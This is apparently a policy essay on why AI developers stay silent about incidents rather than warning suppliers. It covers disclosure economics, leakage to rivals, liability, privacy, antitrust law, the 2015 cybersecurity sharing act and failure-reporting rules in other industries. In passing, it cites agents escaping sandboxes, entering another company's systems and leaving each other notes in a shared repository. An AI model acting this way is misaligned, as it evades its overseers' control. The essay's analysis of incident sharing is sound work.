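A silent developer may also have nothing to disclose because it has not looked. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that some sellers say nothing because they know nothing, so sellers with bad enough news can also stay silent without buyers being able to tell the two apart.

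Suppose that 40 of 100 developers have no incident data, 20 have found no incidents, 20 have found 5, and 20 have found 10. Developers that found 0 or 5 disclose as before. The silent group now consists of the 40 without data, who had 5 incidents on average, and the 20 that know they had 10. The silent group's average is (40 × 5 + 20 × 10) / 60, or about 6.7. A developer that found 10 stays silent because the supplier will treat it as if it had 6.7. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) likewise concludes that this kind of uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

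The assumption that a silent developer may lack data is realistic for AI developers. OpenAI's responders did not understand the evidence they had in June 2026, so a supplier would have been wrong to treat OpenAI's silence as concealment. Better monitoring across the industry would make silence more suspicious, because fewer developers would lack data. If only 10 developers in 100 lacked data, a supplier would expect a silent developer to have had 8.75 incidents on average, and a developer would gain less by hiding its data.

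Disclosure also has costs, such as lawyers' time and lost secrets. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye calls information proprietary if disclosing it reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. An account of how attackers got around a safeguard could easily meet that definition. Suppose that disclosing anything costs a developer as much as being thought to have had two more incidents.

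| Situation | Developers that disclose | Incidents that silence implies |
|---|---|---|
| All have data; disclosure is free | Those with 0 or 5 | 10 |
| All have data; disclosure costs 2 | Those with 0 or 5 | 10 |
| 40% have no data; disclosure is free | Those with 0 or 5 | 6.7 |
| 40% have no data; disclosure costs 2 | Only those with 0 | 6.25 |

When every developer has data, the cost of disclosure doesn't change the outcome. With that cost included, disclosing 5 incidents is as bad for a developer as being thought to have 7, which is still better than being taken for one of the worst. When 40% of developers have no data, outsiders infer at most 6.7 incidents from silence, so the same developer doesn't disclose. A modest cost can therefore keep firms with middling records from disclosing if outsiders already doubt that every firm is looking for incidents.

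Forcing developers to publish what they find could make them less keen to look. In the example with free disclosure, a developer that never looks has to stay silent, and the supplier assumes it had 6.7 incidents. A developer that looks can publish a 0 or a 5 and hide a 10, so the supplier's estimate averages about 3.9. Under a perfectly enforced duty to publish, the supplier would know that a silent developer had no data and would assume 5 incidents. Its estimate for a developer that looks would also average 5, so looking would not improve the developer's reputation. Developers have other reasons to monitor their models, including protecting their users, but a disclosure law would work better if it also required monitoring.

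### A reporting decision in numbers

A developer deciding whether to report a fault has to consider legal and competitive risks as well as its reputation. In this example, which uses invented figures in arbitrary units, a developer has found a fault in a cloud provider's product. A fix is worth 5 to the developer and 20 to the provider's other customers. Reporting the fault creates legal exposure that costs the developer 3. It also creates a 10% chance that the details will reach the provider's own model team, a rival, which would cost the developer 40, so the expected cost of a leak is 4.

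The developer's net gain is 5 − 3 − 4 = −2, so it withholds the report. The fix would have been worth 25 to all the customers together, more than the costs of 7, but the developer does not count the 20 that goes to other customers.

Suppose the provider sets up an internal barrier that keeps such reports from its model team and cuts the chance of a leak to 2%. The expected loss from a leak falls to 0.8, and the developer gains 5 − 3 − 0.8 = 1.2 by reporting. The developer would still gain from reporting at any chance of a leak below 5%.

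A misuse case is harder because the developer can usually ban the user without the supplier, so the supplier's help is worth only 1 to the developer.

| Report | Value to developer | Legal exposure | Expected leak cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault, no protection | 5 | 3 | 4 | **−2** |
| Component fault, with barrier | 5 | 3 | 0.8 | **1.2** |
| Misuse case, no protection | 1 | 3 | 4 | **−6** |
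| Misuse case, with barrier | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | **−2.8** |
| Misuse case, with barrier and no legal exposure | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | **0.2** |

Even with a perfect barrier, the developer would not report the misuse case, because the legal exposure alone outweighs the benefit. Removing the legal exposure as well would make reporting worthwhile, but removing it without the barrier would still leave the developer with a net loss of 3. Paying the developer could also work. For the component fault, a payment of slightly more than 2 would be enough even with no barrier, and some contracts in other industries share costs in a similar way.

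If the supplier has no frontier model, as seems true of Nvidia, the risk of 4 largely disappears and the developer gains about 2 by reporting the fault. The benefit can also outweigh the risk when the supplier is a rival, as it evidently did when Anthropic reported the compiler bug to Google.

The barrier is itself a case of hidden effort, because Anthropic cannot see who reads its reports inside Google. If the barrier cuts the risk to 2% but Anthropic still believes it is 10%, Anthropic's decision will not change. An outside audit of the barrier might therefore be as valuable as the barrier itself.

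The legal term can also change sign. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that risk lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news, and concludes that stricter law may be an efficient way to get companies to disclose information, particularly proprietary information. If a developer's silence exposed it to claims costing more than 3, the law would favour reporting.

### Leaks to rivals

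The standard model of leakage comes from retailing. *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (Li, 2002) studies one manufacturer that supplies several competing shops. Each shop decides whether to share its imperfect estimate of demand with the manufacturer before it receives that estimate. The manufacturer then sets a wholesale price, and each shop decides how much to order.

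Li found two reasons for a shop to keep its estimate to itself. The "direct effect" is that the manufacturer raises its price when it learns that demand is strong. According to a review by Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang, in *Information Leakage in Supply Chains*, the wholesale price in the model is

w = a/2 + (sum of the shared estimates) / (2(k + s)),

where a is the normal level of demand, k is the number of shops that share and s measures the error in their estimates. With a = 100, s = 1 and two shops expecting demand to be 10 and 20 above normal, the price rises from 50 to 55.

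When a shop shares its estimate with the manufacturer, rival shops learn it and adjust their orders, which is called the "leakage effect". A shop that shares nothing can combine the leaked estimates with its own private one, which gives it an advantage over the shops that shared. So no shop shares, although the manufacturer would gain from every extra estimate.

The manufacturer can sometimes buy the information. Li showed that if it pays each shop a fee, full sharing can leave the manufacturer and all the shops better off than no sharing, provided that s is no more than (n − 2)(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of shops. For two shops the limit is zero, so the fee fails if their estimates contain any error. For five shops the limit is 9. Consumers lose from full sharing in this model, but Li was studying sales forecasts, and a safety warning might benefit people outside the deal.

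Within the model, Li found that leakage discourages shops from sharing demand information but encourages them to share cost information, though the direct effect discourages sharing either.

A promise of confidentiality can restore sharing in some markets, but not all. Li and Zhang (2008), in *Confidentiality and Information Sharing in Supply Chain Coordination*, studied shops that compete on price. When competition is intense and the shops' estimates are fairly inaccurate, all of them will share voluntarily if the manufacturer keeps the estimates confidential. Once the manufacturer has the estimates, it would rather leak them. But shops that expect a leak share nothing, so the manufacturer does better by committing to confidentiality in advance. Kong and colleagues describe later work in which shops that compete on quantity refuse to share even under a confidential arrangement with a single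 wholesale price.

The direct effect is probably weak for misuse data. A cloud provider that hears about a fraud ring learns almost nothing about what the developer would pay for servers, and long contracts may have fixed much of the price already. The leakage effect fits better, but in every model that Kong and colleagues review, shops or separate supply chains compete with each other, and the supplier never competes with its own customer. Google competes with Anthropic, which is also its customer. A promise by Google not to pass Anthropic's reports to other customers would not cover Google's own model business, the rival that Anthropic has most reason to worry about.

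Information can also reach rivals through an intermediary. Kong and colleagues retell the case of Newbury Comics, a small American chain that was good at spotting which records would sell. It gave its sales figures to a tracking company, SoundScan, which passed them to record labels and to a firm that managed the shelves at Wal-Mart and other large retailers. Newbury stopped sharing its figures when it realised that larger competitors were using them to decide which records to stock.

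Even if a supplier keeps a developer's report confidential, rivals can sometimes infer its contents from what the supplier does next, which a confidentiality agreement often cannot prevent. If a cloud provider suddenly tightened one particular check on every model it resells, other developers might guess what one of them had reported.

### Free-riding on other firms' security

A developer may stay silent even when it does not fear rivals. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each spend money to prevent a security breach and can share some of what they learn. To isolate obstacles other than rivalry, they assumed that neither firm gains or loses when the other suffers a breach.

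In the simplest version of the model, a firm can use whatever its partner shares in place of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 alone and both share half of what they learn. Each then spends about 6.7 and gets another 3.3 worth of protection from its partner, so both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost. In other versions, sharing makes a firm more secure or slightly less secure, but it always lowers the total cost of breaches and protection.

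When firms can choose how much information to share, each has a reason to hold back. If one firm keeps sharing half, the other spends 5 if it shares nothing, 6.7 if it shares half and 10 if it shares everything. Its spending rises because its partner spends less as it learns more, and so has less to share in return. Gordon and colleagues proved that, without some extra incentive, the only stable outcome is for both firms to share nothing.

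In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said it notified an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. The survey is old and doesn't show why companies stayed silent, so the results are consistent with both free-riding and fear of embarrassment.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms sell competing products and choose how much to invest in security, how much to share and what to charge. Sharing is risky because a leak would frighten customers away. To illustrate that risk, they cite the security firm NGSS, which cut its ties in 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. NGSS accused the centre of passing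 its findings to third parties, including potential competitors.

Sharing also has a benefit that Gordon and colleagues left out. Customers who know that two firms cooperate on security trust both more, which raises demand. When one firm shares more, its rival can charge a higher price, which eases the pressure on the first firm to cut its own. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore found that firms share some information without being forced, that sharing by one firm encourages sharing and investment by the other, and that closer competition can lead to more sharing.

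The two papers differ mainly because of this effect on customers. Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledge that if sharing reduced demand for the other firm's product, the firms in their model would share nothing either. Their optimistic result therefore depends on customers noticing the cooperation and caring about it. That is plausible for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members announced their agreement publicly, but much less so for a private message from Anthropic's security team to a cloud provider, which no customer will hear about.

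Both papers also describe firms of the same kind, each protecting itself against similar attacks. A developer and a chipmaker have different things to protect, so neither can simply substitute the other's work for its own. Free-riding is easier to imagine between a developer and a cloud that resells its model, since both look for fraudsters among the same users. A chipmaker could also free-ride if its largest customers reliably found its component faults for free. It might then spend less on testing, and those customers could not easily tell.

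### Trust in the laboratory

In experiments, people share more than some of these models predict. In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011), volunteers played a manufacturer and its supplier. As in AI, the buyer was better informed. The manufacturer knew more about likely demand and sent the supplier a report, which it could exaggerate at no cost. The supplier then decided how much capacity to build.

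In the hardest of the four versions, the supplier paid 60 for each unit of capacity and sold each unit for 75, so it gained 15 on each unit the manufacturer bought and lost 60 on each one left unsold. The manufacturer resold each unit for 100 and lost nothing on unused capacity, so it wanted the supplier to build plenty. Standard theory predicts that the manufacturer's report will bear no relation to its forecast and that the supplier will ignore the report.

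That did not happen. In the hardest version, a 100-unit increase in the forecast was associated with a 65-unit increase in the report on average, and a 100-unit increase in the report with a 63-unit increase in capacity. Players were paired randomly and anonymously in each of the 100 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

Only eight people played that version. In *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*, Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023) repeated it over 30 rounds with 44 participants at Michigan and 46 at Cornell. For each extra 100 units in the forecast, reports rose by 75 units at Michigan and 72 at Cornell. For each extra 100 units in the report, capacity rose by 59 and 61 units. The players were not entirely honest or trusting. On the Cornell figures, a manufacturer expecting demand of 250 would typically report about 287, and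 a supplier receiving that report would build capacity for about 222.

The participants were students playing for modest sums, though *Network Trust and Trust Behaviors Among Executives in Supply Chain Interactions* (Choi, Özer and Zheng, 2018) later used a forecast-sharing experiment to study trust among executives with an average of 17 years' work experience. A bigger difference is that the manufacturer in the original game had to send a report and could only choose how honest to make it, while a developer can stay silent. The game also had no lawyers and no rivals who could exploit a leak.

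The experiments still give a reason not to read too much into a calculated net gain of −2. Security engineers at a developer and its supplier may deal with each other for years, which should make trust easier than it was between anonymous students. A supplier can also test a reported flaw itself, unlike a forecast.

### Suppliers that would rather not know

Most of these models assume that the supplier wants the information. A cloud provider may not, because once warned, it would have to choose between losing a customer and ignoring the risk.

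Suppose a customer brings a cloud provider a profit of 6, and there is a 20% chance that the public will discover the customer is a criminal. The discovery would cost the provider 5 in embarrassment if it had received no warning, but 50 if it had been warned and done nothing. Without a warning, the provider expects to make 6 − 1 = 5. With a warning, it would expect to lose 4 by keeping the customer (6 − 10), so it suspends the account and makes nothing. The warning protects the criminal's victims but leaves the provider 5 worse off.

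Knowledge can bring legal duties as well. The US chip rule of November 2026 depends on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers, which gives a careless exporter some reason not to ask. Warnings also take time to check, and many may turn out to be useless. If a supplier with its own model received an account of how Claude's safeguards failed and later released a similar safeguard, Anthropic might accuse it of copying.

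However, AWS and Google already look for abuse on their own initiative. Abuse can cost a provider money when thieves run up bills that the real customer refuses to pay. JFrog used OpenAI's reports to advertise how quickly it fixes problems. Suppliers probably have the strongest wish not to know about misuse when the misuser is a paying customer and the harm falls on third parties. In those cases, the developer often has little to gain from warning them either.

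## Liability, privacy and antitrust law as reasons for silence

In the worked example of a reporting decision, legal exposure alone was enough to stop a developer from passing on a misuse case. In practice, that exposure could come from product liability, privacy law, antitrust law or promises of confidentiality. Lawyers at AI companies worry about all of these, but the law often leaves developers more room to warn suppliers than those worries suggest.

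### Records that plaintiffs can obtain

In US civil lawsuits, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other, and from outsiders by subpoena. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that this discourages companies from documenting AI harms. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such harms, and had hoped that companies would share their own records. A plaintiff suing for damages has to establish a harm, however, and a company's frank internal account of what went wrong would be especially useful evidence. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. OpenAI also faces a growing number of product liability suits.

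McGregor advises companies to keep collecting information about incidents and to have their in-house lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For example, engineers could be required to block a certain kind of network connection without being given a description of the escape that prompted the rule. A sandbox's maker could use that requirement too, but might need a full account of the escape to find related weaknesses. Involving lawyers also gives only limited protection, because attorney–client privilege covers requests for legal advice and the advice itself, not the underlying facts.

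The argument rests on McGregor's experience and on how the law works. McGregor does not name a company that kept quiet for this reason. OpenAI has published 19 agent incidents despite the lawsuits against it, so fear of discovery evidently doesn't prevent all disclosure, though it may affect which cases OpenAI publishes and in how much detail.

Reporting a problem to a supplier adds some legal risk beyond that of recording it internally. Plaintiffs can usually obtain the developer's logs whether or not it has warned anyone, but a report also shows when the developer knew about the problem, and plaintiffs may be able to use its wording as an admission. If the report includes the lawyers' analysis, sending it to another company will generally waive legal privilege over that analysis. A supplier blamed for an accident may also use the report in its own defence.

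A developer can avoid most of this extra risk by sending only the software version, the time of the fault and the steps to reproduce it. Staying silent is also risky, because if the same fault later hurts someone else, a jury may think worse of a developer that knew and told nobody.

### Duties that come with knowledge

A warning may change the supplier's legal position more than the developer's. In many US states, a manufacturer that learns of a serious danger in a product it has already sold may have to warn the buyers. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally protects hosting companies from liability for their customers' illegal content, but only until they know about it. If Anthropic reports a phishing site to the cloud provider hosting it, the provider has to act quickly or risk losing that protection.

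Such duties give a supplier another reason not to want to know. They are a weaker reason for the developer to stay silent, because the supplier bears them, and they make the warning useful to the people at risk. A developer can make the duties easier to meet by separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects, so that the supplier knows whether to suspend an account or investigate first.

### Accounts, indicators and counts

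The main US law on disclosing users' messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include disclosure with a user's consent and disclosure necessary to protect the company's own rights or property. The second exception probably fits a developer pursuing people who steal access to its model, but it fits less well when a warning would protect only a cloud provider's other customers.

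How the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. A developer could argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt and can therefore consent to disclosing it, but a cautious lawyer would not want to be the first to test this argument in court.

The Act is much more lenient about other records, such as names and internet addresses. A company may generally give these to anyone except a government body, which can usually get them only with a legal order or in an emergency. The Act therefore makes it easier for Anthropic to give a fraudster's internet address to AWS than to the police. Anthropic would still have to keep the promises in its privacy policy.

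The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers any information about an identifiable person, often including an IP address. A developer needs a legal basis to share such information. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which applies only if the sharing is necessary and the user's own interests do not outweigh it. Fraud prevention and network security count as legitimate interests under the GDPR, but stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences. A developer that handles data only on a business customer's behalf, as Anthropic does on Microsoft's Foundry, generally also needs that customer's instructions to share it.

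| What the developer sends a cloud provider | US law | EU law | Value to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named account:** a customer's name, payment card and prompts | The name and card are usually fine; the prompts need consent or another exception | Personal data throughout; prompts may reveal sensitive facts, and an accusation of crime brings stricter rules | High. It can find the customer and judge the evidence |
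| **Technical indicator:** an internet address and three login times | Usually fine | Often personal data, but network security can justify sharing it | High. It can search its own logs |
| **Aggregate count:** 40 banned accounts used rented servers in May | Fine | Outside the GDPR if nobody is identifiable | Low. It learns of a trend but has nobody to investigate |

Privacy law is therefore a good reason to withhold prompts, but not to withhold every indicator. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details about the identities of the people who published fake dating apps, so it can evidently share even names when it thinks the case is strong. The law probably discourages sharing more when the account holder may be a victim, like the bank whose cloud account thieves had taken over.

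### When the supplier is also a rival

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may exchange some information, but discussing prices, costs, customers or future plans is risky because it can help them coordinate. Exchanges between a buyer and a supplier are normally safer. For example, Anthropic can tell Nvidia about a faulty chip without informing a rival.

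Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, so a conversation between them can be partly "vertical" (between buyer and supplier) and partly "horizontal" (between competitors). Anthropic is acting as a customer if it tells Google's engineers that their compiler corrupts its model's output, but if it adds that it will delay its next model until they fix the compiler, it has also told a competitor about its release plans. An agreement between the two companies not to serve a particular customer could look like a boycott. The FTC (2025), which enforces antitrust law, has already studied the large cloud providers' partnerships with AI developers.

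There is better evidence that antitrust law deters sharing than that the other obstacles do. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record discussions. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. But the Forum would benefit from clearer protection, and the article was written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal on antitrust and AI security collaboration and advised the sponsors of a related bill.

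Antitrust law seems to narrow conversations between AI companies without preventing them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing indicators of distillation with other labs. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). None of this evidence concerns a warning to a supplier. Anthropic reported the compiler fault to Google even though the two companies are rivals.

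Developers have had little official antitrust guidance. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the FTC said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing about cybersecurity. In late 2024, the agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

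New guidance would not stop private lawsuits either. One filed on 18 September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

That lawsuit, like most of the recent political argument, is about a slowdown in development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption so that they can agree to limit development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". These objections barely apply to a warning about a stolen password, which does not restrict what anyone develops or sells. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing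 law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Developers can also reduce the risk themselves. The Frontier Model Forum says it built legal and technical safeguards into its sharing system to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. A developer could similarly send warnings only to a cloud provider's security staff and leave out prices and product plans.

### Trade secrets and customers' contracts

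A developer's knowledge of how attackers get around its safeguards may be a trade secret. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so disclosing it to a supplier without confidentiality terms could end the protection. A confidentiality agreement usually preserves it, and companies with contracts worth billions can easily sign one. Enforcing the agreement is harder. For example, Anthropic would struggle to prove that Google's engineers had copied a safeguard from a report rather than invented it themselves.

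Developers can decide what to leave out of a voluntary report, but industry groups raise concerns about trade secrets when sharing would be compulsory. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said that the auditing and data-sharing requirements in a federal AI bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

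Customers' secrets are harder to deal with because the developer has no right to share them. If a bank's AI agent escapes from a sandbox while handling confidential loans, the sandbox's maker needs to know how it got out, but the bank's contract may forbid the developer to discuss anything the agent did. The developer can ask for permission or remove the bank's details, though either may take time. Sharing would be quicker if the contract already allowed the developer to pass on technical facts about security problems.

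### What the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lowers several of these barriers. The U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other for cybersecurity purposes, even where other laws would forbid it. They must first remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. The exchange is exempt from antitrust law, and the recipient must respect any lawful limits the sender sets. Anthropic could therefore send Google a report on the condition that only Google's cloud security team sees it.

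The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over indicators shared or received in line with the Act. Receiving an indicator creates no duty under the Act to warn anyone or take other action, though other laws may still impose such duties.

The Act blocks lawsuits over the sharing, but a victim can still sue over the incident itself and may be able to use the report as evidence. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, says in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) that a company keeps its legal privilege when it shares indicators with the federal government. The fact sheet does not extend that protection to reports between companies. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section leaves contracts and trade secret rights intact, and does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or future competitive plans.

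The Act is also temporary. Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025 and revived it that November, but it lapsed again at the end of January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed an extension that applied retroactively from the first expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill later moved the end date to 11 December 2026, so the Act was still in force in early December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House's annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate's would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

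The lapses give some idea of how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. A developer and a supplier setting up their first channel would be more like those newcomers than like the Alliance's members.

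As codified in the U.S. Code, the Act defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm from an attack. A "cybersecurity threat" must involve a possible unauthorised effort to harm a computer system or the information on it, and merely breaking a consumer service's terms does not count. The Act therefore excludes many misuse cases but covers some model failures.

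Senators Schiff and Banks proposed broader antitrust protection in July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information in good faith about six kinds of serious AI risk. Suppliers could take part because the bill is not limited to developers. A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it acted only for security purposes, and recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. The bill would not protect anyone from privacy or product liability claims.

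On a plain reading of the two texts, they would cover these cases as follows:

| Information shared | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Artifactory | **Yes.** They are security vulnerabilities | **Probably.** Agents used them to escape containment |
| Stolen cloud keys used to run Claude | **Yes** | **Sometimes.** The theft must create a grave risk or serve a hostile state |
| Copying of Claude by Chinese labs | **Unclear.** It may only break terms of service | **Probably,** if China controls the lab and the threat to national security is significant |
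| Fake dating apps | **Probably not.** They deceive people but need not attack a computer | **No** |
| Requests for help to make a virus more transmissible | **No** | **Possibly,** if the model could substantially help to make a weapon |
| OpenAI's agents entering Hugging Face's systems | **Probably.** The definition does not require a human attacker | **Probably** |
| Agents leaving each other notes in Artifactory | **Doubtful.** They used credentials OpenAI had given them | **Possibly,** if the notes made them much harder to control |
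| Compiler fault that corrupted Claude's answers | **Probably not.** It was not a security weakness | **No** |

CISA's fact sheet confirms that the 2015 Act covers AI-related information that fits its definitions. The bill summary from the Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), therefore goes too far in claiming that AI threat-sharing has no equivalent protection now. Daniel thinks the definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation.

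### Reporting duties and safe harbours

The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to mandatory reporting. California's 15-day deadline, for example, runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If the developer emails its cloud provider about an agent's escape on 3 May, the state could later use the email to argue that the 15 days began that day.

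The developer would have to report a qualifying incident even if it never emailed the supplier, so the email mainly makes it harder for the developer to claim ignorance later. That is a reason to fear sharing only if the developer is unsure whether an incident qualifies or hopes to avoid reporting it. A regulator could help developers who are unsure by stating that an early warning to a supplier is not an admission that the incident meets the legal threshold.

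A safe harbour would go further by legally limiting how shared information can be used against the company that shared it. Critics fear that such protections let companies escape responsibility for the harm itself. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as quoted in ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability*.

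The bill would be a poor way to encourage warnings to suppliers, because its reported conditions reward published reports and a developer could meet them without telling a supplier anything. It would also weaken one reason developers have to prevent harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop to other rules.

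A narrower protection could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's warning to a supplier as proof of fault, while still letting them prove the same facts from logs and testimony. US courts already treat repairs similarly. A plaintiff generally cannot use a company's repair of a hazard after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs.

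## Laws in other industries that send failure reports to the maker

US law requires a hospital to tell the manufacturer of a medical device when the device may have contributed to a patient's death or serious injury. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* bars private plaintiffs from using the hospital's report in court unless whoever made it knew it was false. They can still sue over the injury and use other records to prove it.

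The hospital is the manufacturer's customer, so its report goes up the supply chain, as a developer's warning to a chipmaker would. Chemical and aviation law contain similar duties, and US food law lets a regulator impose such a duty case by case. In December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add one for security flaws. The TREAD Act of 2000 requires carmakers and tyre makers to send data only to a regulator, but Congress passed it after a supplier had withheld failure data from its largest customer.

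| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, Article 34 (EU chemicals) | New information on a substance's hazards, or doubts about the supplier's safety advice | Any business in the chain tells its immediate supplier | None stated | Each member state sets its own |
| EU airworthiness rules | A fault or event that endangers an aircraft, or may do so | Airline or maintenance firm tells the authority and the designer | 72 hours | The authority can restrict or withdraw the firm's approval |
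| US medical device reporting | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Hospital tells the manufacturer, and also the regulator if the patient died | 10 working days | Federal enforcement action |
| US Reportable Food Registry | A food will probably cause death or serious illness | Food company tells the regulator, which can order it to tell its supplier | 24 hours to the regulator, which sets the time for the supplier | Federal enforcement action |
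| TREAD Act (US vehicles and tyres) | Deaths, injuries, complaints, warranty claims and similar data | Manufacturer tells the regulator | Every quarter | Fines, at first up to $15 million for a related series of violations, and prison in some cases |

### Chemicals

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires suppliers of hazardous chemicals to provide a safety data sheet listing the hazards and the precautions users should take. Article 34, headed *Duty to communicate information on substances and mixtures up the supply chain* (2020), requires a business that learns something new about a substance's hazards to tell its supplier, whatever the substance is used for. The business must also report anything that casts doubt on the recommended precautions, but only for uses the data sheet covers.

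Suppose a furniture factory finds that a varnish eats through the gloves recommended in the varnish's data sheet. The factory tells the wholesaler, who must tell the manufacturer. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as REACH, then requires the manufacturer to update the data sheet without delay and send it free to everyone it supplied in the past 12 months, so the factory's discovery can also protect workers at other companies.

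Article 34 sets no deadline, although *Information in the Supply Chain*, from Ireland's regulator, the HSA, tells users to inform suppliers without delay. By contrast, Article 33 gives a supplier 45 days to answer a consumer who asks whether a product contains certain dangerous substances, according to the UK government's *Review of Article 33, Duties on suppliers to provide information* (2023). Article 34 also doesn't require anyone to send a copy of the warning to an authority, so nobody can easily count the warnings or notice a missing one.

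Inspections show poor compliance with REACH generally. In 2013, the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, reported that 67% of 1,181 inspected companies had broken at least one provision of REACH or the related labelling rules (*Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*). Later inspections covered especially dangerous substances that companies may use only with authorisation. Mondaq's *ECHA enforcement forum project finds most downstream users adhere to fundamental authorization* reports that suppliers had failed to pass the conditions of use down the supply chain for 35% of the substances checked. Chemycal reports that inspectors found unauthorised use in only 3% of inspections, but found users breaking the conditions in 26%.

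None of these figures covers Article 34 alone. The 35% concerns information going down the chain, where suppliers fill in a standard document that customers can ask for. Companies probably don't handle upward warnings much better, since those have no standard document and no customer who can ask for them.

### Aviation

An aircraft's designer and the regulator learn of a fault at the same time. The Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA's) *ORO.GEN.160 Occurrence reporting*, the UK's version of a rule inherited from the EU, requires an airline to report malfunctions and technical defects to both the CAA and the organisation responsible for the aircraft's design. The CAA's *CAMO.A.160 Occurrence reporting* requires similar reports within 72 hours from firms that manage an aircraft's airworthiness. It covers events that may have endangered the aircraft but did not end in an accident.

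If a mechanic in Manchester finds a crack in a landing gear bracket, the mechanic's firm only needs to report what it knows. The designer may have received a similar report from a firm in Madrid that week, and can spot a pattern that neither firm could see alone. According to EU guidance reprinted by Balloonwiki, a reference site for balloonists, designers need adequate reports so that they can issue instructions to owners. Some designers, such as the Finnish aerospace company Patria, make reporting easy by offering an online form, which Patria has on its *Occurrence Reporting* page.

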